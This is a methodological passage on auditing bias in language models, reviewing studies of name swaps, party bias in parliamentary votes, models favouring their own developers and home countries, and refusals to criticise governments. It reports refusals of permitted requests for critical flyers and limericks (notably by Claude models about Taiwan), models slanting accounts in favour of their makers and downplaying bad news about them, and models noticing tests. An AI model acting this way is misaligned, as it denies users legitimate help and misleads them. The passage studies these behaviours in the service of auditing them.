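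An analysis of how much a name changes a model's answers should use the unstandardised probabilities, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the effect. After standardising, a sentence in which the name moves the probability of "credible" between 1% and 2% counts as much as one in which it moves between 20% and 80%. Because every sentence then has the same spread, an entity's average can be far from zero only if its scores are broadly consistent across sentences. Larger models had larger average scores in absolute terms (0.105 against 0.076 for smaller ones), but this may mean that their preferences were more consistent across sentences rather than that the name changed their answers more.

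### Whether the sentence really settles the answer

A name swap is good evidence of bias only if the text alone settles the right answer. The models' accuracy suggests that this was truer of some tasks than others. Their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for judging countries' credibility but 0.38 for grading companies' regulatory violations on a six-point scale. If a sentence could describe either a moderate or a major violation, a careful reader might reasonably use the company's record to decide between them.

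The evidence of bias is stronger when a name makes the model wrong more often. On the credibility task, the F1 score for North Korea was 0.16 below the average. Accuracy was also lower for entities with unusually high or low scores.

A name can affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to the person who bears it. Elbouanani and colleagues looked for politicians whom the models treated alike and found that the closest pairs mostly shared a first name, such as Jacek Ozdoba and Jacek Zalek. For little-known people, the models may have been responding to the name's sound or origin. An auditor who suspects favouritism toward an obscure politician should include invented people with the same first name as a control.

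Sentences written by a language model may also produce different biases from sentences people write. To check this, the researchers took news reports, tweets, financial news and fact-checked claims, and masked the names. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the sentences where other details identified the person or company, and wrote a matching set of artificial sentences. For seven models in three languages, the researchers correlated the entities' scores on the two sets. Of the 105 correlations, 87 were 0.80 or higher, and the lowest was 0.57.

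This is good evidence that artificial sentences rank entities in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence about DIF, because an entity can have the same average in both sets even if different sentences produce it. The check covered sentiment, political stance and truthfulness, but not tasks such as judging breaches of international law.

All the results come from choices between fixed labels. The researchers warn against extending them to open-ended answers, and they didn't test closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

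### Israel's score on international law

Israel averaged +0.149 on three of the four country tasks. On the fourth, which asked whether a breach of international law was ordinary or serious, it scored −0.427. The average over all four tasks is

(3 × 0.149 − 0.427) / 4 = 0.005.

A DIF analysis would flag the law task, using the other three tasks as the matching score, because Israel did about 0.58 worse on law than its other scores predict. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would miss this and conclude that the models treat Israel almost exactly like a typical country.

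The amount of DIF measured for Israel depends on the reference group. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and China also scored poorly on the law task, perhaps because the models associate military activity with breaches. Israel might show much less DIF compared with those countries than with the average country. The reversal appears in an average over 16 models, so it probably reflects what many texts say about Israel and international law rather than one developer's bias.

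Every sentence in the experiment names a country, so no anchor leaves Israel out. The data therefore support only the relative claim that Israel does worse on law than on the other tasks.

Companies show similar reversals. Financial firms scored +0.103 for the quality of their products and −0.139 for regulatory violations.

### Motions with a party's name attached

Political judgements often have no right answer. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote for or against real motions from the Dutch (2,701), Norwegian (10,584) and Spanish (2,480) parliaments. Each model voted on every motion without a party's name, and again with the motion attributed to each party in turn, from the far left to the far right.

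The Entity Bias Index (EBI) measures how much a party's name changes a model's support:

EBI = 100 × average over motions of (vote with the party named − vote with no party named),

where a vote for is 1 and a vote against is 0. If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 52% of the same motions when they come from the Spanish far-right party Vox, the EBI for Vox is −8.

Right-wing and far-right parties had the clearest negative scores, including the PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Positive scores were generally smaller and less tied to ideology, and they came mostly from small or old models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

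Gains and losses in support can cancel out in the EBI. A score of −8 could mean that a party lost 8% of votes because of its name, or that it lost 20% and gained 12%. The study's heatmaps show positive and negative bias separately, which matters for a model like the Spanish Águila-7B, where most parties had both.

If a model already votes for 95% of motions, its EBI can't exceed +5, but it could fall to −95. If the models supported most motions by default, this limit could partly explain why the negative scores were larger.

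Some models also shifted in the same direction for nearly every party. Llama 2 7B and Falcon3-7B became more supportive of Spanish motions whichever party's name was on them, while Mistral-7B became less supportive of almost all Norwegian ones. Here is an invented example of how to separate such a shift from favouritism:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, EBI | +12 | +11 | +13 | +12 |
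| Model 1, difference from average | 0 | −1 | +1 | |
| Model 2, EBI | +1 | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Model 2, difference from average | +4 | +3 | −7 | |

Model 1 has large scores but hardly distinguishes between the parties. Model 2 appears to penalise party C according to the EBI, but the differences from the average suggest a smaller penalty and some favour toward A and B. The EBI is the better measure if mentioning a party has no effect in itself. An auditor could test whether it does by attributing the motions to an invented party.

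Every motion appears under every party's name, so a DIF analysis could compare the model's responses to the same motion under two names. If a model supports 300 motions only when they are attributed to Spain's Socialists and 100 only when they are attributed to Vox, the matched-pairs form of the Mantel-Haenszel procedure gives an odds ratio of 3. The analyst could then repeat the count by topic, because Vox's name might reduce support for motions on immigration but not for motions on fisheries. The EBI would average these two results together.

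Even a large odds ratio would not show that the model was treating a party unfairly, because a party's name can be reasonable evidence of how a vague motion would work in practice.

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues also tried five changes to the prompt, such as replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose" or reversing their order. Small models changed a noticeable share of their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini changed few, but the overall pattern of party bias stayed nearly the same. Mistral-7B gave no usable vote in about 15% of its responses to Dutch motions, so its Dutch scores are less reliable than the others.

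### Forecasts after a mention of the model's own developer

Researchers can also mention a company in a place where its name should not affect the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed models a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, arguing that such models are not the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They then asked how likely it is that any company will reach AGI through language models by 2035. They varied only the company tagged at the end of the post, which was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. They used three wordings and collected 1,000 answers for each combination of model, wording and company.

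The table gives the change in the forecast, in percentage points, when the tag named the model's own developer instead of another company. A positive number favours the developer, because the post criticises the technology it sells.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +4.5 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.2 | +1.4 | +6.0 | +3.2 |
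| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.5 | +0.4 | −9.7 | −3.9 |

The two newer Claude models favoured Anthropic under all three wordings. The GPT models' results changed direction from one wording to another. Gemini was less optimistic when the post tagged Google, but most of that result comes from the casual wording. Without that wording, Gemini's average would be about −1.

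With 1,000 answers per combination, the published confidence intervals are narrow, such as 5.1 to 6.8 points for Opus 4.7 under the casual wording. These intervals account for randomness between runs but not for the choice of wordings. Treating the three wordings as a sample of those an auditor might have used gives a 95% interval of −2.9 to +9.3 points for Opus 4.7's average and −17 to +9 for Gemini's.

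Opus 4.7 favoured Anthropic more consistently in a similar experiment, in which the user was considering investing in a company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Naming Anthropic lowered the forecast by 5.0, 8.1 and 6.5 points under the three wordings. Treating the wordings as a sample gives an interval from −10.4 to −2.7, which excludes zero. However, it is less clear here that the name is irrelevant, because a model might read the question as being about that company's prospects. Gemini's reasoning sometimes singled out Google's strengths and weaknesses, and its forecasts were about 1 point higher when the user named Google.

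Gemini's results are a reason to use two-sided tests. An auditor who looked only for favour toward the developer would have missed Gemini's shift, which was as large as the one in Opus 4.7. In a joint test of whether models favour their makers, Gemini's results would also have offset some of the evidence from Claude.

The table compares different companies within one model, so the companies' reputations still affect the results. All six models answered about all six companies, so a DIF analysis could remove the effect of reputation with a double difference. The untagged version of the post could serve as an anchor to show whether mentioning Anthropic raises Claude's forecasts or mentioning the other companies lowers them.

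Betley and colleagues also gave coding agents four answers to each question and asked for the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all of the answers, but a file credited them at random to two Claude and two GPT models. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, where an unbiased agent would choose each in 25%. Claude's preference may partly reflect Anthropic's general reputation rather than favour toward its own developer, because an agent running Alibaba's Qwen, which had no label of its own in the file, also preferred the Anthropic labels. An agent running GPT-5.4 preferred the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but showed no preference between the GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3 labels on proofs.

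In another experiment, the user was weighing an interesting job against a better-paid offer elsewhere and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A DIF analysis could treat each paper as an item and find which ones the model cites more often because of the company's name. The researchers developed most of their experiments on Claude models, so the results may make Claude look worse relative to its rivals.

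### Telling a model that it is its rival

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed a model's ties to a company without changing the model. In their main test, a word-association task, the model receives two names and a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "terrible", and writes one of the names after each word. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means that one name gets all the good words and the other all the bad ones.

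On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly preferred their own names. When the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference disappeared, with scores of 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. This was probably because the model is identified as ChatGPT in the website's system prompt but not through the API. When asked which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0.

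The researchers then added one line to the system prompt that identified the model either correctly or as its rival in the comparison. They tested preferences between the models' names, between the companies, and between the companies' chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Model and preference | Score with true identity | Score with rival's identity | Midpoint | Half the difference |
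|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% | 54% | 44 points |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% | 49% | 41 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% | 65% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% | 44% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o, Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% | 24% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% | 96% | 1 point |

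The last two columns separate reputation from favour tied to identity. Let r be the score that the two companies' reputations alone would produce, and f the favour a model adds to the company behind its stated identity. The model scores r + f with its true identity and r − f with the rival's. The midpoint of the two scores is r, and half their difference is f. For GPT-4o, OpenAI and Google have similar reputations, and nearly all of the preference follows the stated identity. Pichai has a better reputation than Altman, and GPT-4o still prefers him when its stated identity is ChatGPT, though by less than with the rival's identity.

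This calculation assumes that the favour is equally strong in both directions and that neither score is close to its minimum or maximum. The results for Gemini and Pichai violate the second assumption, because a score of 95% leaves little room for the model's stated identity to raise it.

A name swap can't make this separation because changing the name also changes the reputation attached to it, and the double difference relies on other developers' models to estimate that reputation. An identity swap changes only the model's stated identity. The same model judges the same two companies, so whatever it learned about them in training is present in both conditions and cancels out.

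Lehr and colleagues told models that they were "Kingo", an invented model made by an invented company called Ramp AI. The models preferred both, although neither had a reputation that could explain the preference.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. If merely reading the name made the model favour it, "You are not ChatGPT" should have had the same effect as "You are ChatGPT". It didn't, and often strengthened the preference for the other model. If the model was playing a part to please the user, an instruction to be neutral and unbiased should have changed its behaviour, but Gemini's preferences stayed the same and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly. This doesn't fully rule out role-play, since a model could play a loyal ChatGPT that describes itself as neutral.

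Word association is a long way from advising a customer, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. In one experiment, a hospital wanted to know how safe a medical chatbot was:

| Identity in GPT-4o's prompt | Chatbot powered by GPT | Chatbot powered by Gemini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 | −0.55 |

The midpoint of the gaps is −0.20, so GPT-4o rated the Gemini chatbot slightly higher, setting aside the effect of identity. The stated identity shifted the gap by about 0.35 points in favour of whichever chatbot matched it. An auditor with only the first row would have estimated this effect at 0.15. Identity had a statistically significant effect in eleven of twelve such experiments, which also covered security software and job candidates who had praised one of the models. In the twelfth, the effect was in the same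 direction but not significant.

The paper's standardised effect sizes are less informative and harder to interpret than its percentages and rating points. One comparison has a Cohen's d of −46.6, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Cohen's d divides the effect by the variation between responses, and 240 runs of the same prompt hardly varied.

For the word lists, a DIF analysis would treat the stated identity as the group and each word as an item. It would miss an equal shift on every word, but it would flag "honest" or "safe" if they moved much more than "wonderful". That would suggest that the bias concerns particular virtues, which matters more to a customer than a general preference for the name. Anchor items could be questions about two companies with no connection to AI, such as two carmakers, to check that the identity line does not change how the model handles the task in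 general.

GPT-4o looked impartial until the prompt stated its identity, so an auditor who finds no bias through a programming interface may have missed favouritism that website users would see. The auditor should repeat the test with the public product's system prompt. Newer models may identify their maker without a prompt and may reject a false identity. The swap would then have little effect and would underestimate f.

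An identity swap cannot detect a loyalty that doesn't depend on the model's stated identity. If someone had trained a model to favour company X whatever the prompt says about its maker, X would do equally well under both identities, and the calculation would attribute all of that favouritism to X's reputation. A double difference with other developers' models could still detect the loyalty, as long as those models didn't share it.

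## Audits of how released models treat their developers and home countries

Finke and Casper tested whether each company's released models treat bad news about that company more leniently than other models do. They used the models as released, whereas an identity swap uses a prompt to tell a model who made it. Their study follows Design A, and its regression amounts to a DIF test. Audits of how models treat countries, governments and parties use simpler comparisons.

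### 21 models and 206 negative stories

Finke and Casper drew their stories from two years of New York Times articles and popular links on Hacker News, a technology forum. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each story for relevance, controversy and reputational risk, and grouped stories about the same event. The researchers kept up to 50 stories per company. The search produced only ten stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so they added five more about DeepSeek and ten more about Alibaba by hand. They also added 17 stories suggested by outside experts. They dropped 19 stories because they could not get the full text, which left 206.

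The researchers chose three models each from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Google, including each company's oldest and newest main models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They then preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers.

The 25 prompt templates imitate messages from ordinary users. They include requests for a summary and questions about whether the story is accurate, whether the author is biased, whether to cancel a subscription, and whether an employee should leave the company. A judge model from one of the seven companies scored each answer from 1 to 5 separately for flattering language, downplaying the problem, and leaving out damaging facts. The answer's favourability score is the average of the three.

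One of the most favourable answers was about Grok's searches for Musk's posts. When the user asked how to change their dealings with xAI because of the episode, Grok 4.3 said no changes were needed and praised xAI's transparency and speed.

The regression is

score = average + model + story + judge + template + partiality × own + error,

where "own" is +1/2 if the story is about the model's developer and −1/2 if it is not. The model term absorbs general leniency, and the story term absorbs both the seriousness of the story and the company's common reputation. Finke and Casper scaled partiality so that 1 would mean the best possible scores for a model's own company and the worst possible for all others. An estimate of 0.25 is therefore one point on the 1-to-5 scale.

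| Company | Partiality | 95% interval | Points on the 1-to-5 scale | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 | +0.59 | below 0.00001 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 | +0.33 | below 0.00001 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 | +0.19 | below 0.00001 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 | +0.14 | below 0.00001 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 | +0.02 | 1 |
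| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 | −0.04 | 0.34 |

Models from four companies treated their makers more favorably than the other terms predict, and the effect for xAI was about four times the effect for OpenAI. The p-values include Holm's correction for testing seven companies.

### The regression as a DIF test

The story term corresponds to the story's intercept in a factor model. If every story also has the same loading, a model's favourability adds the same amount to all its scores, as the model term does. Partiality is then how much higher the intercepts of a company's own stories are, on average, for its own models. SIBTEST estimates the same quantity, called bundle DIF, but it matches models on favourability, whereas the regression subtracts it.

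Equal loadings are a strong assumption. Suppose company A's models are 0.4 points more lenient than others on the typical story, and stories about A have a loading of 1.5 and the rest have a loading of 1. A's models will score A's stories 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points higher than other models do, and the other stories 0.4 points higher. The regression would estimate a partiality of 0.2 points, about the size of Anthropic's estimate, even though A's models don't favour A. If A's models were stricter than average, the same error would hide real favouritism.

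An item response model would relax this assumption by estimating each story's discrimination. A graded response model would also allow for unequal steps between ratings and for scores that crowd near the end of the scale. But 21 models are too few to estimate 206 discriminations, so a more realistic version would estimate one for each company's bundle. A simpler check is to take the 18 models that A did not make and plot each one's average score on A's stories against its average on the rest. A slope close to 1 supports the assumption.

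The study also lacks anchor items from outside the AI industry, because every story is about one of seven competing AI companies. If xAI's models treated xAI exactly as other models do but scored its six rivals 0.59 points lower, the estimate would still be +0.148. One answer from DeepSeek V4 Pro both favored its developer and criticized a rival. Asked whether OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data was a reason for more regulation, the model dismissed the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own data collection. Stories about carmakers or banks would help to separate favoritism toward the developer from harshness toward its rivals.

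With two companies, the double difference gives only the sum of their models' favour toward their makers. Including seven companies lets the regression estimate each company's favour separately, because models from the six other companies also discuss that company's stories. This works only if those models don't favour or penalise particular competitors.

A reader reanalysed the question about the AI bubble from the study by Betley and colleagues and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Claude, forecast a lower chance of a crash when the user was considering Anthropic. Relative to the forecasts the models gave when no company was named, Gemini reproduced most of Claude's shift. The reader concluded that the raw gap could not show that a model favours its own developer without a reference model that has no stake in the companies. One of the study's researchers replied that Gemini's shift came entirely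 from answers that weighed Anthropic's particular circumstances, and that such answers did not explain Claude's shift. He added that Claude also favoured Anthropic on less ambiguous tasks. Gemini may not be a neutral reference, because Google is an investor in Anthropic.

### How much the p-values prove

Finke and Casper calculated their p-values with a Freedman-Lane permutation test, which does not assume that the errors follow a normal distribution:

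1. Fit the regression without the partiality term, and record each answer's residual, the part of its score that the regression does not explain.
2. Shuffle the residuals among answers that share a developer, a judge's company and a template, and add them back to the predicted scores.
3. Fit the full regression to these artificial scores and record the partiality estimate.
4. Repeat a million times. The p-value is the share of artificial estimates at least as far from zero as the real one.

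For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the real estimates lay at the very edge of the million artificial ones, so chance variation between answers does not plausibly explain them.

But the shuffle moves answers one at a time, as though answers about the same story were independent. Anthropic's three models gave 2,304 answers about Anthropic. If Alibaba's models gave as many about Alibaba, each of the dozen or so stories about Alibaba received about 190 answers. If Alibaba's models happen to treat one of these stories leniently, perhaps because their training data included a mitigating fact, all 190 or so answers about it shift together.

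To see how much this could matter, suppose a model's favour toward its developer varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Both that figure and the number of OpenAI stories below are invented. The last column accounts only for the variation between stories, not for other noise.

| Company | Stories | Estimate in points | Published interval | Interval if stories vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
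| OpenAI | 50 (assumed) | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| DeepSeek | about 15 | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Alibaba | about 12 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.09 | −0.30 to 0.33 |

On this assumption, OpenAI's result would be borderline, and Alibaba's models could favour Alibaba as much as DeepSeek's appear to favour DeepSeek. Finke and Casper acknowledge that the small number of stories about the two Chinese companies limits how far the results extend to other stories, but say their search was comprehensive, so the findings should hold at least for all the negative stories available today. That is a fair defence of treating the stories as fixed, since a study that covers nearly every suitable story has little sampling error. It does not show that the findings would hold for next year's scandals. Anyone with the models' answers could estimate the actual variation between stories, or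 repeat the permutation test by shuffling whole stories.

The number of models raises the same issue. In an analysis that they had not preregistered, Finke and Casper estimated partiality for each model separately. The last column below treats a company's three estimates as a random sample of the models it might make:

| Company | Estimates for its three models | 95% interval for the company |
|---|---|---|
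| xAI | Grok 4.20 +0.183, Grok Build 0.1 +0.130, Grok 4.3 +0.130 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 +0.133, R1 +0.065, V4 Pro +0.048 | −0.03 to +0.19 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 +0.057, Sonnet 4.6 +0.047, Opus 4.7 +0.037 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b +0.047, GPT-4o +0.032, GPT-5.5 +0.031 | +0.01 to +0.06 |

Only DeepSeek's interval includes zero, because V3.2 was much more partial than the other two. For xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, the agreement between models supports the researchers' argument that the results don't depend on which three models they picked. But the three models answered questions about the same stories, so their agreement does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of stories.

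Estimates for the other nine models ranged from −0.026 for Llama 3 70B to +0.017 for Llama 4 Maverick. Google's Gemma 4 31B was slightly harsher on Google than expected (interval −0.046 to −0.005), but one or two such results could occur by chance among 21 models.

Finke and Casper claim only that some AI models favour their makers, and these results don't show that models in general do. The seven company estimates average +0.043, and treating the companies as a sample gives an interval from −0.01 to +0.10, which includes zero.

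At all four companies with a significant effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial, though Grok 4.3 only tied with Grok Build and GPT-5.5 was less partial than GPT-4o by just 0.001. If a model's age had nothing to do with its partiality, this would happen about 1 time in 81, but the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results. They suggest that newer models may really be less partial, that they may be better at recognising tests, or that the pattern may be a coincidence.

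### Checks on rival explanations

A model may doubt a story because the events happened after its training data ended. Finke and Casper therefore repeated the analysis, adjusting for whether each story came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. The estimate for Anthropic fell from +0.047 to +0.045, and the estimates for the other three companies did not change.

Anthropic's result may be partly due to its models doubting that the stories were real. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models suspected fabrication in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. This difference of 13 percentage points would explain the whole effect of 0.19 points only if doubting answers scored about 1.4 points higher than trusting ones. If the models doubt stories about Anthropic more than equally recent stories about its rivals, that doubt is itself a form of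 favouritism.

The judges could also have been biased, since some graded answers about their own makers. The researchers replaced the term for a model's own company with one for the judge's own company and found no significant effect. The largest estimate was +0.016, for Alibaba. The researchers had not told the judges which model wrote each answer. This check tests for favouritism by judges toward their makers, but not for errors that all the judges share.

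Some models may have recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mentioned that they might be in a test in at least 23 answers, mostly when a template gave only a headline. Finke and Casper note that a model could behave better when it suspects a test, but these two tended to respond by dismissing negative information about Anthropic, which raises their partiality. The researchers suggest basing future tests on real users' questions.

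Testing through a programming interface may also have hidden some favouritism. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred OpenAI only when a prompt stated the model's identity, so OpenAI's estimate could be higher on the ChatGPT website.

The paper lists the errors in its preregistration. The preregistration was inconsistent about whether the tests were one-sided or two-sided, and the scoring rubrics for two templates ran in the wrong direction. The researchers reversed those two scales and reported two-sided tests, the more cautious choice. One-sided tests would not have changed which companies had significant results.

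### Three possible causes

Finke and Casper consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true. One is that a company intentionally trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. Finke and Casper cite the passage in Claude's constitution about harm to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of intent because the passage covers only harm from Claude's own actions.

The second explanation is that a company caused the bias by accident, for example by training a model on employees' writing, which may be unusually positive about the company. OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the assistant to consider OpenAI's broader goals when interpreting the spec's principles, which might lead a model to defend the company.

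Finally, the tendency may have emerged without any such influence. A model that can identify its developer might treat the developer's reputation as useful for its own preservation or influence. Finke and Casper regard this as a form of misalignment, meaning the model pursues a goal its developer did not choose.

An auditor could narrow down the causes of Grok's partiality toward xAI by giving Grok the same 206 stories with a prompt that identifies it as Claude. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, preferences followed the identity in the prompt, which flattering training text about one company would not explain by itself. If Grok's partiality disappeared, the stated identity was causing it. If it remained, it more likely came from something Grok learned about xAI in training, though neither result would establish what xAI intended.

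### Do models favour their home countries?

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate countries and six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They ran GPT-4o 5,000 times, DeepSeek 1,200 times, Grok 3,000 times and Mistral 10,000 times over three days in March 2025. These total 19,200 runs, but the degrees of freedom in the paper's main tests imply over 31,000 responses. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusions, because all the runs used the same questionnaire and more runs could not show how other wordings would change the ratings.

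The paper measures absolute bias by comparing one model's ratings of different leaders, and relative bias by comparing different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi Jinping, so the absolute comparison does not suggest a bias toward China. But it rated Xi 1.06 points higher than Mistral did, 1.38 higher than GPT-4o did and 1.64 higher than Grok did, so the relative comparison does suggest one.

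Neither comparison is enough to show favouritism. The first leaves in the leaders' reputations, and the second leaves in DeepSeek's general leniency. The published gaps between models allow a double difference, which removes both. Here is DeepSeek's overall rating of each leader minus the average of the other three models' ratings:

| Leader | DeepSeek's rating relative to the other models |
|---|---|
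| Xi Jinping | +1.36 |
| Vladimir Putin | +0.78 |
| Emmanuel Macron | +0.70 |
| Donald Trump | +0.65 |
| Volodymyr Zelenskyy | +0.03 |
| Joe Biden | −0.03 |

DeepSeek was 0.43 points more generous than the others to the average leader besides Xi, so its extra favour toward Xi is about 0.93 points. This figure rises to 1.36 with only Biden and Zelenskyy as anchors and falls to 0.58 with only Putin. The extra favour toward Xi remains in each case, but the comparison with Putin suggests that some of it may reflect leniency toward authoritarian leaders rather than bias toward China.

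Mistral, a model from a French company, showed no such favour toward Macron. DeepSeek and GPT-4o rated him higher, and only Grok rated him lower. After the same adjustment, Mistral's rating of Macron was 0.24 points lower than expected. DeepSeek rated China and Russia higher than the Western models did, but it rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

Chang and colleagues also checked that the models were not rating names at random. They added three invented leaders, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek correctly treated them as unknown at least 99.8% of the time. Changing the temperature moved DeepSeek's average ratings by no more than 0.6 points. But the study has only one model from each developer, so its finding that this version of DeepSeek favoured Xi cannot be generalised to Chinese models as a whole.

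The language of the prompt also affected the ratings. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, and GPT-4o showed broadly similar differences between languages, though it rated Xi much lower. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. Since American developers made both models, the likely cause is Chinese-language training text rather than bias toward a home country. An auditor should therefore calculate the double difference separately in each language, because comparing DeepSeek in Chinese with GPT-4o in English would count the effect of the language as favouritism.

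When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its reasoning described the topic as highly sensitive and mentioned avoiding commentary on domestic policies. Its final answer then declared support for his leadership. The researchers interpret this as evidence of an explicit rule imposed on the model. Training on cautious text could produce similar reasoning, so the trace suggests such a rule but doesn't prove it.

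Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes a study which found that a model's political outlook often resembles that of its developer and the developer's home country. This shared ideology, rather than bias toward the country itself, could explain why a model favours its developer's home country. For example, a model that values economic growth over civil liberties would rate many governments differently, including ones with no connection to its developer.

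### Requests to criticise governments

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, measured models' behavior as well as their stated opinions. In March 2026 it sent ten models from six companies the same seven requests about four leaders or institutions in each of ten countries and territories, repeating every request five times. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 responses.

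Two of the requests, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. The models refused 14% of these requests about places that permit criticism of the authorities, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% about places that punish it, such as China and Thailand. Each model received the same requests about every government, so its general tendency to refuse cannot explain the gap. A shared belief about the risks of protest in Thailand could explain it, as could knowledge of local law.

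The differences between models are therefore more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none of either kind. The rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models differ between the report's text and its tables in a way that suggests swapped labels, so readers can't tell from the published rates whether DeepSeek's models protect China more than other models do.

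Taiwan shows the clearest double difference. It permits criticism, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 47.5% and 7.5%. These gaps average 37.5 percentage points, while the average for the other eight models was about 6, whichever labels are right. Something specific to the Claude models therefore added about 31 points. The size of this difference is uncertain because each model's rate for Taiwan comes from at most 40 responses to eight prompts.

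Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it said no. The refusals should not be called favouritism, because a model can refuse to criticise a government and still advise against supporting it. Combining refusals and opinions into one favourability score would partly cancel these two effects.

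### Voting advice and opposing political views

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots match voters to the right party. Its *AP warns* (2025) compares four chatbots with two established online voting aids. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, which had to name the three best parties for each of 1,500 fictitious voters.

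The chatbots' top choice was the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% and 25%. Several parties almost never appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025).

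This design resembles a DIF test more closely than most audits do, because the voter's positions serve as the matching variable. A chatbot also has to rank the parties, so it cannot rate them all highly, and general leniency does not affect the results. The parties' prominence still can, since chatbots may name the PVV often because Dutch news mentions it often. One chatbot chose the two parties in over 80% of cases. If all four chatbots answered equally often, the other three averaged about 48%, so around 32 points of that chatbot's rate are specific to it. Even this excess might reflect a tendency to name the best-known party on each side rather than favour toward either.

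The AI companies' own measurements are less useful for finding a favoured party. Anthropic scored six models on how evenly they handled pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

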